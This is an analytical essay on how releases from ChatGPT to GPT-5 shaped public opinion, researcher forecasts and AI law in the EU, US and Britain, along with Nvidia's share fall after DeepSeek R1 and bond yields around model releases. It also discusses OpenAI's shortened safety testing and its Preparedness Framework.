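In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety tests. According to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), eight people, some staff and some outside testers, said they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months but its new reasoning model, o3, for only days. Sources attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

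Part of the contrast with GPT-4 comes from what was counted, because its six months included safety research and repeated improvements as well as tests. OpenAI was also moving towards evaluations that could keep up with more frequent releases, and faster tests aren't always worse. But the testers complained of less thorough work and too few resources, which automation doesn't explain. Their statements are the best evidence that competition reduced testing, although testers may not fully know the reasons for their deadlines.

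The same month, OpenAI said in its announcement of the revised *Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

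If "more protective" means more protective than the rival's, the last condition prevents one kind of race to the bottom, in which two companies with this clause use it to undercut each other in turn. Each would have to stay more protective than the other. But both could lower their protections to just above those of the least careful developer, which needn't have any such rule. The condition about overall risk may not stop them, since a company can argue that its model adds little danger once a similar one is available. Each dangerous release makes that argument easier to make, so the clause constrains companies less as the industry becomes less careful.

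## How ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed opinion and law

Google announced a rival within ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Governments took longer, but by the first anniversary of the launch, the European Parliament had voted to impose duties on the developers of large models, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI, and Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety. Officials had begun some of this work before ChatGPT existed, so it cannot be credited with all of it. Comparing texts from before and after the launch can separate the old parts from the new.

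### What the theory of focusing events predicts

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden event that pushes an issue onto the government's agenda. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984. He argued that policy changes when three things come together: a problem that officials notice, a solution that somebody has already worked out, and a favourable political mood. A focusing event makes officials notice the problem, which gives people with a ready solution a chance to propose it while everyone is discussing the problem.

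Thomas Birkland later made the idea easier to test. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives his definition of a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or suggests future harm that could fall on a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody knows in advance which will matter. Most disasters draw a burst of attention but have little other effect. School shootings in the United States repeatedly dominate the political agenda without changing the law, whereas the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

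ChatGPT fits part of this definition. It appeared suddenly, and legislators could try it on the same day as everybody else. It fits less well on harm, because critics could point to students submitting essays it had written and to jobs that might disappear, but not to deaths or environmental damage. Kingdon also counted a policymaker's personal experience as a possible trigger, and a free chatbot made that experience easy to get. Politico's *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI*, published in March 2023, mentions two German members of the European Parliament who gave speeches drafted by ChatGPT.

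Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* that product launches can also be focusing events. They suggest that ChatGPT caused more discussion than OpenAI's earlier image generator, DALL·E, because more jobs involve writing than drawing, machine-written text is harder to recognise, and Microsoft's backing added weight. They also describe the launch as a carefully staged spectacle, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's modest research preview. If a release with so little staging can become a focusing event, companies probably can't choose which of their releases will become one.

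The theory predicts that attention will jump almost everywhere after such an event and that much of it will then fade. It predicts that law will change mainly where somebody already has a draft. The theory is rather hard to disprove, because an event that changes nothing can always be classified as merely "potential".

### What the public thought

The most widely quoted opinion figures are American. In Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023), respondents said whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in a survey of 11,201 adults conducted from 31 July to 6 August 2023. Only 10% were more excited in the later survey.

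The December survey was taken after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November, so the 14-point rise excludes any immediate reaction. That reaction was probably small, because the share had already been 37% in November 2021. Americans became more worried over the eight months after the December survey, which also brought GPT-4, the new Bing, two open letters about the dangers of AI and extensive press coverage. The survey data can't separate their effects.

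Growing awareness doesn't explain the rise by itself. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI went up by 7 points, to 33%, but in December this group had been less concerned than people who had heard a little (31% against 39%). If those 7 points consisted entirely of people moving from "a little" to "a lot", and concern within each group had stayed the same, overall concern would have changed by

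$$0.07\times(31-39)\approx -0.6 \text{ points.}$$

Instead, concern rose by 16 points among those who had heard a lot and by 19 among those who had heard a little.

Discussion of ChatGPT on Twitter became more critical mainly because the people who joined it later were more sceptical, while the early enthusiasts mostly kept their views. Rauchfleisch and colleagues found this by analysing 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users in 117 countries between 30 November 2022 and 1 February 2023. People whose jobs involved programming or mathematics tended to join early and be positive, while people who wrote for a living came later and were more sceptical.

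National culture also mattered. Users from individualistic countries posted earlier and were more negative. The researchers had predicted the earlier posting but had expected these users to be more favourable.

These results are compatible with Pew's, because people who join a debate late can change its tone but can't raise the figure in a random sample of all adults. The Twitter data also stop in February, before GPT-4. Perhaps few people changed their minds in the first two months and many did in the next six. Either way, anyone who judged public opinion from the tone of social media that winter would have mistaken the arrival of new speakers for people changing their minds.

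In a YouGov poll dated 3 April 2023, 46% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. The poll came less than three weeks after GPT-4's release and less than two weeks after an open letter called for a pause in training larger models. Without an earlier poll that asked the same question, we can't tell how much of this concern was new.

### What researchers and forecasters thought

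AI researchers also changed their forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports two surveys of people who had recently published at leading AI venues. The first ran from 12 June to 3 August 2022 and had 738 participants, and the second ran from 5 to 24 October 2023 and had 2,778.

Researchers in both surveys estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The 2023 survey added researchers from four more venues, but their opinions were similar to those of researchers from the original two, so the wider sample doesn't explain the 13-year shift.

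Forecasts for particular abilities moved much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a good school history essay, the expected date moved 1.0 year earlier on average, though for 11 of them it moved later. Respondents' general impression of AI seems to have changed more than their assessment of what machines could do, as one would expect after the release of a vivid product.

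The contrast is smaller in percentage terms, though. The expected wait for machines that could do everything fell by about 35%, from 37 years to 24. For a task that researchers in mid-2022 expected in ten years, the wait would have fallen by about 20%, to about eight years, by October 2023.

The forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, participants who named the year by which the forecast event had a 50% chance of happening put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a wait of 34 years. That gap is larger than the whole shift between the surveys. Both surveys mixed the two question forms, so the gap doesn't explain the shift, but it is a reason not to read much into the exact dates.

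Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, moved to earlier dates. The following readings appear to come from the same question, about a fairly weak form of AGI defined as a single system that can do four specified tasks.

| Date of reading | When the community expected weak AGI |
|---|---|
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 |
| 19 April 2022 | November 2032 |
| 3 July 2022 | March 2029 |
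| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 |
| 24 March 2023 | A little over two years later |

Most of this fall came before ChatGPT. *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) attributed the April drop to recent research papers. A commenter there pointed out that the number of forecasters on the question had grown from 284 to 354 in a month, so newcomers with shorter timelines may have lowered the forecast without anyone changing their mind. The forecast had also swung before, from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 in October 2021.

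The date moved another 17 months closer between July and December 2022, but ChatGPT launched only nine days before the last reading. New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022), which recorded the change, considers whether ChatGPT moved the forecast and concludes that if it did, it was "not by much".

The Metaculus forecast kept falling after GPT-4. Commenters on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) disagreed about the trend for full AGI, and the data were noisy enough to support either reading. Some thought the big change had come in early 2022 and the forecast had been nearly flat since. Another fitted a line to all the predictions since January 2022 and found a steep, continuing fall.

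The papers Leong's commenters had in mind included Google's on PaLM, a language model the company had described but not released. Announcements could therefore change the views of people who followed the field closely. One commenter said they might not change other people's views because the publicity for GPT-4 sounded much like the earlier publicity for IBM's Watson, and most people would have to use a system to tell that GPT-4 worked and Watson didn't.

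Surprisingly, professional researchers changed their forecasts later than amateur forecasters did. They could read the same papers, yet the 2022 survey, conducted after those papers came out, gave almost the same forecast as the 2016 one. This may be because the researchers were asked about a much harder milestone. A system that can do every human job can seem far off even when one that passes four tests seems close. Researchers may also, like everyone else, have been persuaded more by a product than by papers.

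### More talk of AI in parliaments

*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied parliamentary debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, Singapore and Switzerland. It found that discussion of AI rose steeply in all four after ChatGPT's release, driven mainly by ethics and regulation. American legislators stressed defence, Singapore's talked about innovation and the workforce, and members of the European Parliament concentrated on ethical governance. Swiss legislators said comparatively little about AI, and mostly discussed regulation.

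US state legislatures had already considered more than 150 bills on AI and algorithmic tools between 2019 and 2022, many of them about how government agencies used such tools. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) examined opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. Their preliminary finding was that academics were steering the discussion while politicians stayed relatively quiet. So a parliament can talk much more about AI than before and still be following other people's arguments. Talk is also a weak measure of policy, so the next three cases concern what governments put in writing.

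### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by intended use and put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring. A model like GPT-3 has no single intended use, so it fitted this scheme badly. In the usual account, given by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2023), this problem became clear after ChatGPT came out.

The drafts show that member states' governments had found the gap months earlier. In May 2022 France, which was chairing the Council's negotiations, circulated a text with a separate title on general-purpose AI. The text defined such systems by their ability to perform generally applicable functions, including question answering and translation, and covered open-source software (Council of the EU, 2022). Officials discussed it on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency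 defines requirements for general purpose systems*.

| Date | Text | Rules for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | Almost none |
| May 2022 | French draft in the Council | A definition and a separate title |
| 6 December 2022 | Council's agreed position | Some high-risk requirements apply, with details left for later |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties on foundation models, written into the law |
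| June 2024 | Final Act | Duties on general-purpose models, with more for those posing "systemic risk" |

The Council of the EU adopted a cautious position six days after ChatGPT's launch, too soon for the chatbot to have shaped it. According to the Council's press release (2022), some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems that could become part of high-risk ones, but only after the Commission had consulted, assessed the impact and specified in a further legal act how they would apply.

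Parliament's version went further by imposing duties on the providers of foundation models, which it defined as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog, called this perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. According to a Council of the EU comparison, the two approaches differed mainly in that Parliament regulated the model itself, before anyone built it into a product, and put the requirements directly into the law instead of leaving them to the Commission.

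Another clause, which closely fitted ChatGPT, would require providers of models that generate complex text, images, audio or video to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a detailed summary of their use of copyrighted training data, according to the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023). GALA (2023) reported that Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

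A May 2023 Associated Press story, reprinted in Macau Daily Times as *In global rush to regulate AI, Europe set to be trailblazer*, reported that legislators had considered covering general-purpose systems but weren't sure how, or whether they needed to. "Then ChatGPT kind of boom, exploded," said Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act. *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking* (2024) reports that in February 2023 he and his colleague Brando Benifei had already suggested amending the list of high-risk systems.

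Together, the drafts and Tudorache's account make a good case that ChatGPT strengthened the rules but did not originate them. MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* made the second point in 2023, in reply to Politico's headline. It also warned that politicians might be tempted to rewrite AI law after every advance that attracted enough hype.

The release date mattered more here than in any other case. The Council had settled its text before ChatGPT came out, so it wrote its rules without the chatbot in mind. Parliament voted 196 days after the release and wrote its rules while the chatbot was prominent in the news. If OpenAI had waited to launch a chatbot with GPT-4 in March 2023, Parliament would have had 92 days. That might have been enough time to write rules in response, given how much of the framework the Council had already drafted, but negotiators would have had less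 time to agree on rules as detailed. A launch in the autumn of 2023 would have come after both institutions had fixed their positions.

But in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy lobbied for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on foundation models. France and Germany had young companies building such models, so they had reason to worry about the cost of the rules. The final Act kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest for the most capable models.

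### The US hearing and executive order

The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023 is probably the clearest American example of ChatGPT drawing political attention. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened it by playing a synthetic version of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Altman then testified, alongside the AI researcher Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM, and proposed that the government license the most capable models. OpenAI had testified in Congress about GPT-2 in 2019 with far less publicity. Altman probably would not have been the main witness in 2023 if OpenAI had still been selling only an API.

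Congress held more hearings, including one in July with Amodei, but passed no general AI law. Kingdon's theory offers an explanation. The senators had a problem and an interested public, but no existing bill comparable to the EU's draft.

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers to tell the government about the training and safety testing of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The requirement needed no new statute because it relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. No released model was known to have used that much computation, so the rule was aimed at GPT-4's successors rather than the products that had alarmed people.

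Other parts of the order had a longer history. Eight weeks before ChatGPT's launch, the White House had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which dealt with discrimination, privacy and automated decisions. Congress had directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a framework for managing AI risks in a law that took effect in January 2021. An administration with these plans would probably have issued some kind of AI order anyway. The reporting rule for very large models is more likely to have resulted from the 2023 releases, because the Blueprint contained nothing like it. But the rule could also have come from the open letters, or from officials who had worried about advanced AI for years and now had the president's attention.

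Companies also helped shape the response. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, treat the rise of generative AI as a focusing event that strengthened large technology companies, which used their control of the technology and their political influence to become central to making policy about it. The hearing gives this some support. OpenAI, whose product had caused the concern, also supplied the leading witness. He recommended licences, which OpenAI could obtain more easily than a small competitor could, though he may also have sincerely believed in them. When a release alerts legislators to a danger, they also turn to the developer for advice, which complicates OpenAI's claim that early releases give governments time to regulate.

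### Britain and the Bletchley summit

Britain changed course fastest. On 29 March 2023 the government published a white paper proposing light-touch regulation that emphasised innovation. On 12 June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain early access to their models so that it could study the risks. Dazed called this something of a U-turn. Sunak had already announced an international summit on AI safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.

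Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, concludes that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis, which followed the releases of late 2022 and early 2023 and the talk of existential threats they prompted. The order of events supports this, but the products alone were probably not enough to change the government's mind. Its white paper came out four months after ChatGPT and 15 days after GPT-4, and showed no sign of the change.

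White papers take months to write, so ministers may have published an old plan. But on 24 May Sunak met the heads of the three companies, and on 30 May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was closer to the new policy in time and content than ChatGPT's release was. It probably wouldn't have reached front pages if readers hadn't spent the previous six months trying the technology, so the release may have influenced policy mainly by giving an audience to people who were already worried.

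Britain also had its own reasons for taking a leading role. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Rachovitsa, 2025) connects that role to the International Technology Strategy Britain adopted in 2023. Britain was also outside the EU and looking for an issue on which it could convene other countries. It was competing with the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which were working on AI governance at the same time. In *Governance fix?*, Ulnicane counts their efforts and the British summit as the first international initiatives dedicated to generative AI. The American order came out two days before the Bletchley summit, which suggests that the summit gave Washington a deadline.

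### How long the changes lasted

Public concern lasted longer than the theory would predict. Roughly half of Americans were still more concerned than excited about AI in 2024 and 2025, long after ChatGPT was new. Later products and people's own experience of AI at work may have sustained the concern, so its persistence can't all be attributed to the first release. Expert opinion also kept changing. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that specialists and proven forecasters surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026 expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier.

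Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This resulted from the election rather than from DeepSeek's release of R1 the same day, since the Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024. In Britain, the government that followed Sunak's declined to sign the declaration of the next major AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. It also renamed the AI Safety Institute, which had been set up around the time of Bletchley, the AI Security Institute. Rachovitsa calls the change in British policy a sharp turn with major implications for other countries.

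The EU's rules have proved the most durable, mainly because they are the hardest to undo. A president can withdraw an order with a signature, whereas changing the AI Act requires the agreement of both Parliament and the Council. Both institutions have since begun to change it, and an amending text from the Council of the EU (2026) cites late technical standards and the slow creation of national oversight bodies. But those standards concern high-risk systems, which the Commission's proposal covered from the beginning, rather than the duties on general-purpose models that Parliament pressed for after ChatGPT.

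## Markets and rivalry with China after o1 and DeepSeek R1

The next large advance after GPT-4, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, attracted far less attention than ChatGPT had. OpenAI released a preview of o1 to paying users on 12 September 2024. On 20 December it announced results for a stronger model, o3, but did not release it until 16 April 2025. Between those dates, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free reasoning model about as good as o1. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI, lost more market value in a day than any company ever had. OpenAI had shown similar abilities four months earlier without any comparable reaction.

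### Why few people noticed o3

OpenAI announced impressive results for o3. *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025) reports that it solved about 72% of the problems in a version of SWE-bench, a test built from real software faults, up from a best score of 4.4% a year earlier. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that tests how well systems adapt to new tasks, o3 scored 75.7% within the organisers' $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* called this a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities".

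Yet Lovely found that many mainstream news sites did not mention o3 in the following weeks, while headlines in leading newspapers suggested that AI was slowing down. Those headlines had some basis, because reports in November had described shrinking gains from making models larger. The day before the o3 announcement, Willison (2024) described a new dominant view that this kind of scaling was dead and that letting models compute for longer before answering was the way forward. Anyone who heard only that scaling was dead would have thought that progress had stalled.

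Lovely didn't count articles, and part of the silence may have been due to the holidays, since OpenAI announced o3 five days before Christmas. But reporters also couldn't try the model, so they had to judge it by its scores on tests that few readers had heard of. The public couldn't check the ARC-AGI results even after OpenAI released o3 in April, because the released model, as OpenAI confirmed, was not the version ARC Prize had tested.

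Lovely worried that policymakers would ignore progress they couldn't see first-hand. Some officials were better informed than the public because the American and British AI safety institutes had tested o1 before its release. But those institutes employed specialists for this work, and most legislators had no similar reason to follow benchmark scores.

### From V3 to the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek published the cost figure that later alarmed investors with V3, the model from which it built R1.

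| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 and puts its training cost at $5.576 million |
| Monday 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 on a US market holiday |
| Friday 24 January | R1 ranks third on Arena's leaderboard; DeepSeek's app has about 1 million downloads |
| Monday 27 January | The app has 2.6 million downloads and leads Apple's US chart; Nvidia falls 17% |
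| Wednesday 29 January | OpenAI suggests that DeepSeek may have distilled its models |
| Friday 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model |

The ranking comes from China Daily's *China's DeepSeek surpasses ChatGPT in US app downloads* (2025), and the download figures come from Economy Middle East. Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, and its shares fell by the largest percentage since March 2020, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history*. Dell, Oracle and Super Micro, whose data centre businesses rely on Nvidia's chips, all fell by at least 8.7%, NBC DFW reported. An index of chipmakers fell 9.1%.

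When Nvidia's shares fell on 27 January, V3's cost figure had been public for a month and R1 for a week. If investors quickly absorbed everything published about AI, the shares should have fallen sooner. Investors may have been waiting for confirmation of DeepSeek's own test results. By the weekend, outsiders had ranked the model and many people had installed the app. But according to market commentary that Taboga cites, investors were partly reacting to the model's low training cost, which neither the ranking nor the downloads confirmed.

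The delay therefore looks at least partly like a delay in attention. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) says that R1 interested machine-learning specialists at once, while wider public attention peaked on 27 January. The study took that date from app rankings, share prices and press coverage rather than from its own data, so it doesn't independently confirm the timing. Google searches for DeepSeek rose fiftyfold between 20 and 27 January, but some people presumably searched because they had read about Nvidia. The app's rise is better evidence that attention came first, because the app was popular before American markets opened that Monday.

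Investors' existing positions may have made the fall larger. A trader quoted in Daily Sabah's *Making waves in US, China's DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on App Store* called AI shares a "crowded trade" and said DeepSeek gave people a reason to get out. When many investors hold the same shares and each expects the others to sell, modest news can cause a large fall.

By July 2026 investors seem to have been watching Chinese releases more closely. Taboga finds that they reacted almost immediately to Moonshot's Kimi K3, though Nvidia's shares fell only 4.6% over two trading days. Two cases are too few to establish that investors had learned, especially with so much other news around the Kimi K3 release.

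The delay also matters for anyone measuring the effects of releases. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* dates R1 to 20 January. Its shortest windows end one trading day after a release, so they miss Nvidia's fall. Its longest window runs for five trading days and just includes it. A researcher using only the short windows would conclude that R1 hardly affected the market.

### Whether investors misread the cost figure

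The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the $5.576 million training cost by multiplying 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and it states that the total excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also covers only V3, not the extra training that produced R1. Bank of America called the figure "misleading" the day after the crash, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported, but the mistake was to compare one DeepSeek training run with an American company's total spending.

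Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the fullest case that people had overreacted. He wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be behind the best American models by roughly a factor of two, so a model like V3 should have cost about eight times less than those models had a year earlier. If Sonnet cost $30 million, for example, the predicted cost of V3 would be about $3.8 million, and DeepSeek's figure would be slightly above that. But the factor of two was Amodei's own judgement of a competitor. Without it, the predicted cost would be $7.5 million, and DeepSeek's figure would be slightly below that. In either case, V3 would not have been a dramatic break from the trend.

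Amodei thought V3 was the real innovation and R1 was less interesting, since it essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1. He suspected that R1 drew so much attention partly because it showed users its reasoning, which OpenAI had hidden. If he was right, an interface choice raised public awareness more than the engineering did, much as happened with ChatGPT.

He also found Nvidia's fall "baffling", because companies that learn to train models more cheaply have usually spent the savings on training better ones. In July 2025, Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion, which fits his argument. But investors had a reasonable worry, whatever the cost figure. If a rival can match a frontier model within months and give it away, the companies that build frontier models may earn less and eventually buy fewer chips. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't publicly traded, so investors with this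 worry would have sold shares in suppliers such as Nvidia instead.

### How companies and governments used R1

The release of o3-mini, OpenAI's most visible move after R1, was probably not much of a response to it. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes o3-mini as OpenAI's answer to R1, but Altman had said in December, when he announced o3, that o3-mini would arrive around the end of January. The two OpenAI price cuts that the analysis reports from those days are more likely to have been a reaction. OpenAI also complained that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which nobody had confirmed when the analysis appeared. If the complaint was true, OpenAI had helped DeepSeek catch up by making its own models available.

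The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and both sides of the debate over these export controls could cite R1. Critics could say that the controls had failed, or had even pushed Chinese engineers to do more with less. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's releases made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". DeepSeek had trained V3 on a chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, and reportedly owned about 50,000 chips of that generation. Amodei thought controls could never have kept a few tens of thousands of chips out of China, but could keep out the millions he expected much more powerful AI to need. However, he had called for stronger controls a few weeks before R1, and his company, Anthropic, would benefit if a competitor had fewer chips.

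Politicians also used R1 to support existing arguments. President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry on 27 January, and two days later Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut American ties with Chinese AI. In March, OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking, and asked for relief from state AI laws. But Trump had ordered officials to remove barriers to AI development on 23 January, before the market fell, so R1 strengthened an existing case for deregulation.

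R1's effect on export controls is even harder to find. Amodei wanted the government to ban the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell in China. The administration restricted the chip in April 2025 but moved to allow sales again in July. Such a quick reversal would be hard to explain if Washington had concluded from R1 that tighter controls were essential.

R1 was an unusual signal between states because foreign governments could verify only part of it. Anyone could download the weights and test whether a Chinese company had matched o1, but nobody outside DeepSeek could fully check what the training had cost. Amodei noted that outsiders can verify a model's size but not how much text its developer trained it on, and the cost depends on both. Much of the argument about whether export controls worked therefore rested on a cost figure that DeepSeek's rivals had to take on trust.

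### Bond yields around model releases

Nvidia's fall followed a single release. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks for a general pattern in the yields on US government bonds, the interest rates that investors accept for lending to the government. If investors expect AI to make everyone much richer, they have less reason to save, so yields should rise. Yields should also rise if investors fear that AI will kill everyone, because savings would then be worthless.

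The study covers major models that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek released in 2023 and 2024. Eighteen models came out on 17 dates, and 15 of those dates had enough trading days on either side. The full version of o1 is among them, but R1 came out too late to be included. Andrews and Farboodi compared yields 15 trading days before each release with yields 15 trading days after, then did the same with five days. To see whether chance could explain the results, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates and measured the same changes around them.

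Yields fell around releases, with a median decline of more than 0.1 percentage points for most bonds. The decline began two to five days before the release and lasted at least three weeks. For 30-year bonds, random dates produced a change that extreme only about 4% of the time. For 10-year bonds they did so 15% of the time, so the evidence there is weak. Yields did not move by larger amounts than usual around releases, but they moved down more consistently. Andrews and Farboodi had expected larger moves without a consistent direction, since good and bad surprises about AI should push yields in different directions.

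In their simple economic model, falling yields mean that investors came to expect slower growth in consumption, greater uncertainty, or a lower chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or an end to scarcity). Uncertainty seemed to matter little. If the whole effect came from extreme outcomes, the average release lowered their perceived yearly probability by about 0.21 percentage points, or 3.1 points over all 15 releases. A probability can't fall below zero, so investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 3.1%, unless other news kept raising it. That implies a chance within ten years of about

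$$1-(1-0.031)^{10}\approx 27\%.$$

Bond investors seem unlikely to have thought this in early 2023, which is a reason to doubt either the model or the size of the estimate.

With only 15 dates, a few coincidences could matter a lot. For example, GPT-4 and the first Claude came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The results stayed similar when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one date, but some lost statistical significance when they dropped two or three. The findings were also weaker for 2024 alone.

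In July 2026 Andrews and Farboodi published a revision with 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025, this time leaving DeepSeek out of the main sample. Yields still fell, but the implied effect of each release was about half as large. The declines were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Yields did not clearly change around the other 13. This is better evidence that AI news was responsible, though the sorting is imperfect. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, for example, came out two days apart, so nobody can tell which moved the forecast. They found no clear pattern in Nvidia's shares or the wider stock market, so the crash after R1 was not typical of model releases.

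Yields may fall for reasons other than pessimism about growth. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest in thetwocents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that good news about AI could improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi are doubtful, because the price of insurance against an American default did not shift clearly around releases. Yields could also fall if AI makes wealthy people richer and they save much of the gain in safe bonds.

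The pattern may also hold only for closed models, since Björkegren found that yields rose around open-weight releases. Unlike the 2026 revision, Björkegren's study found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts forward and those that pushed them back, perhaps because it combined open and closed models in that comparison. It also found no meaningful difference between Chinese open models and those from other countries, although R1's Chinese origin dominated the political argument over its release. The samples are small enough that the study could have missed a moderate difference.

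## GPT-5 and why frequent small releases made progress look slow

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4, and within days many commentators had concluded that AI progress was stalling. Progress had in fact sped up considerably. The top score among public models on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose 20 points in the year ending with GPT-5's launch, compared with fewer than 4 in the year before. People had made the opposite mistake about DeepSeek R1 in January.

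### A famous name on a modest step

Much of the expectation for GPT-5 came from its name. OpenAI had used about 100 times as much computing power to pretrain GPT-3 as GPT-2, and about 100 times as much again for GPT-4. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-5 broke this pattern, according to remarks by Rohan Pandey, who worked on it, in *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that continuing the pattern would have taken about $10^{27}$ computing operations.

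GPT-5's final training run used less computing power than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February. Epoch AI attributes this partly to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and reason through problems. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more computing power to develop than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

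Altman had raised expectations further before the launch by posting a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon from Star Wars, which drew almost six million views, according to Gary Marcus's *GPT-5*. The launch went badly. The live demonstrations had bugs and many charts were mislabeled, according to Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*. GPT-5 was several models behind a router, a program that sends each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and the router malfunctioned. Users ran into tight limits and disliked the new personality. OpenAI had also withdrawn its older models without warning. Some 3,000 people petitioned to get one back, and the company restored GPT-4o. Altman conceded that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things", according to Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*. On the betting site Polymarket,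 the chance that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% in an hour.

Many of these faults had little to do with the model's ability. GPT-5 ranked first in every category on Arena's leaderboard, and according to Obsolete, it cost less than a tenth as much per token as GPT-4 had. Altman told journalists that business demand for OpenAI's models doubled after the release, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

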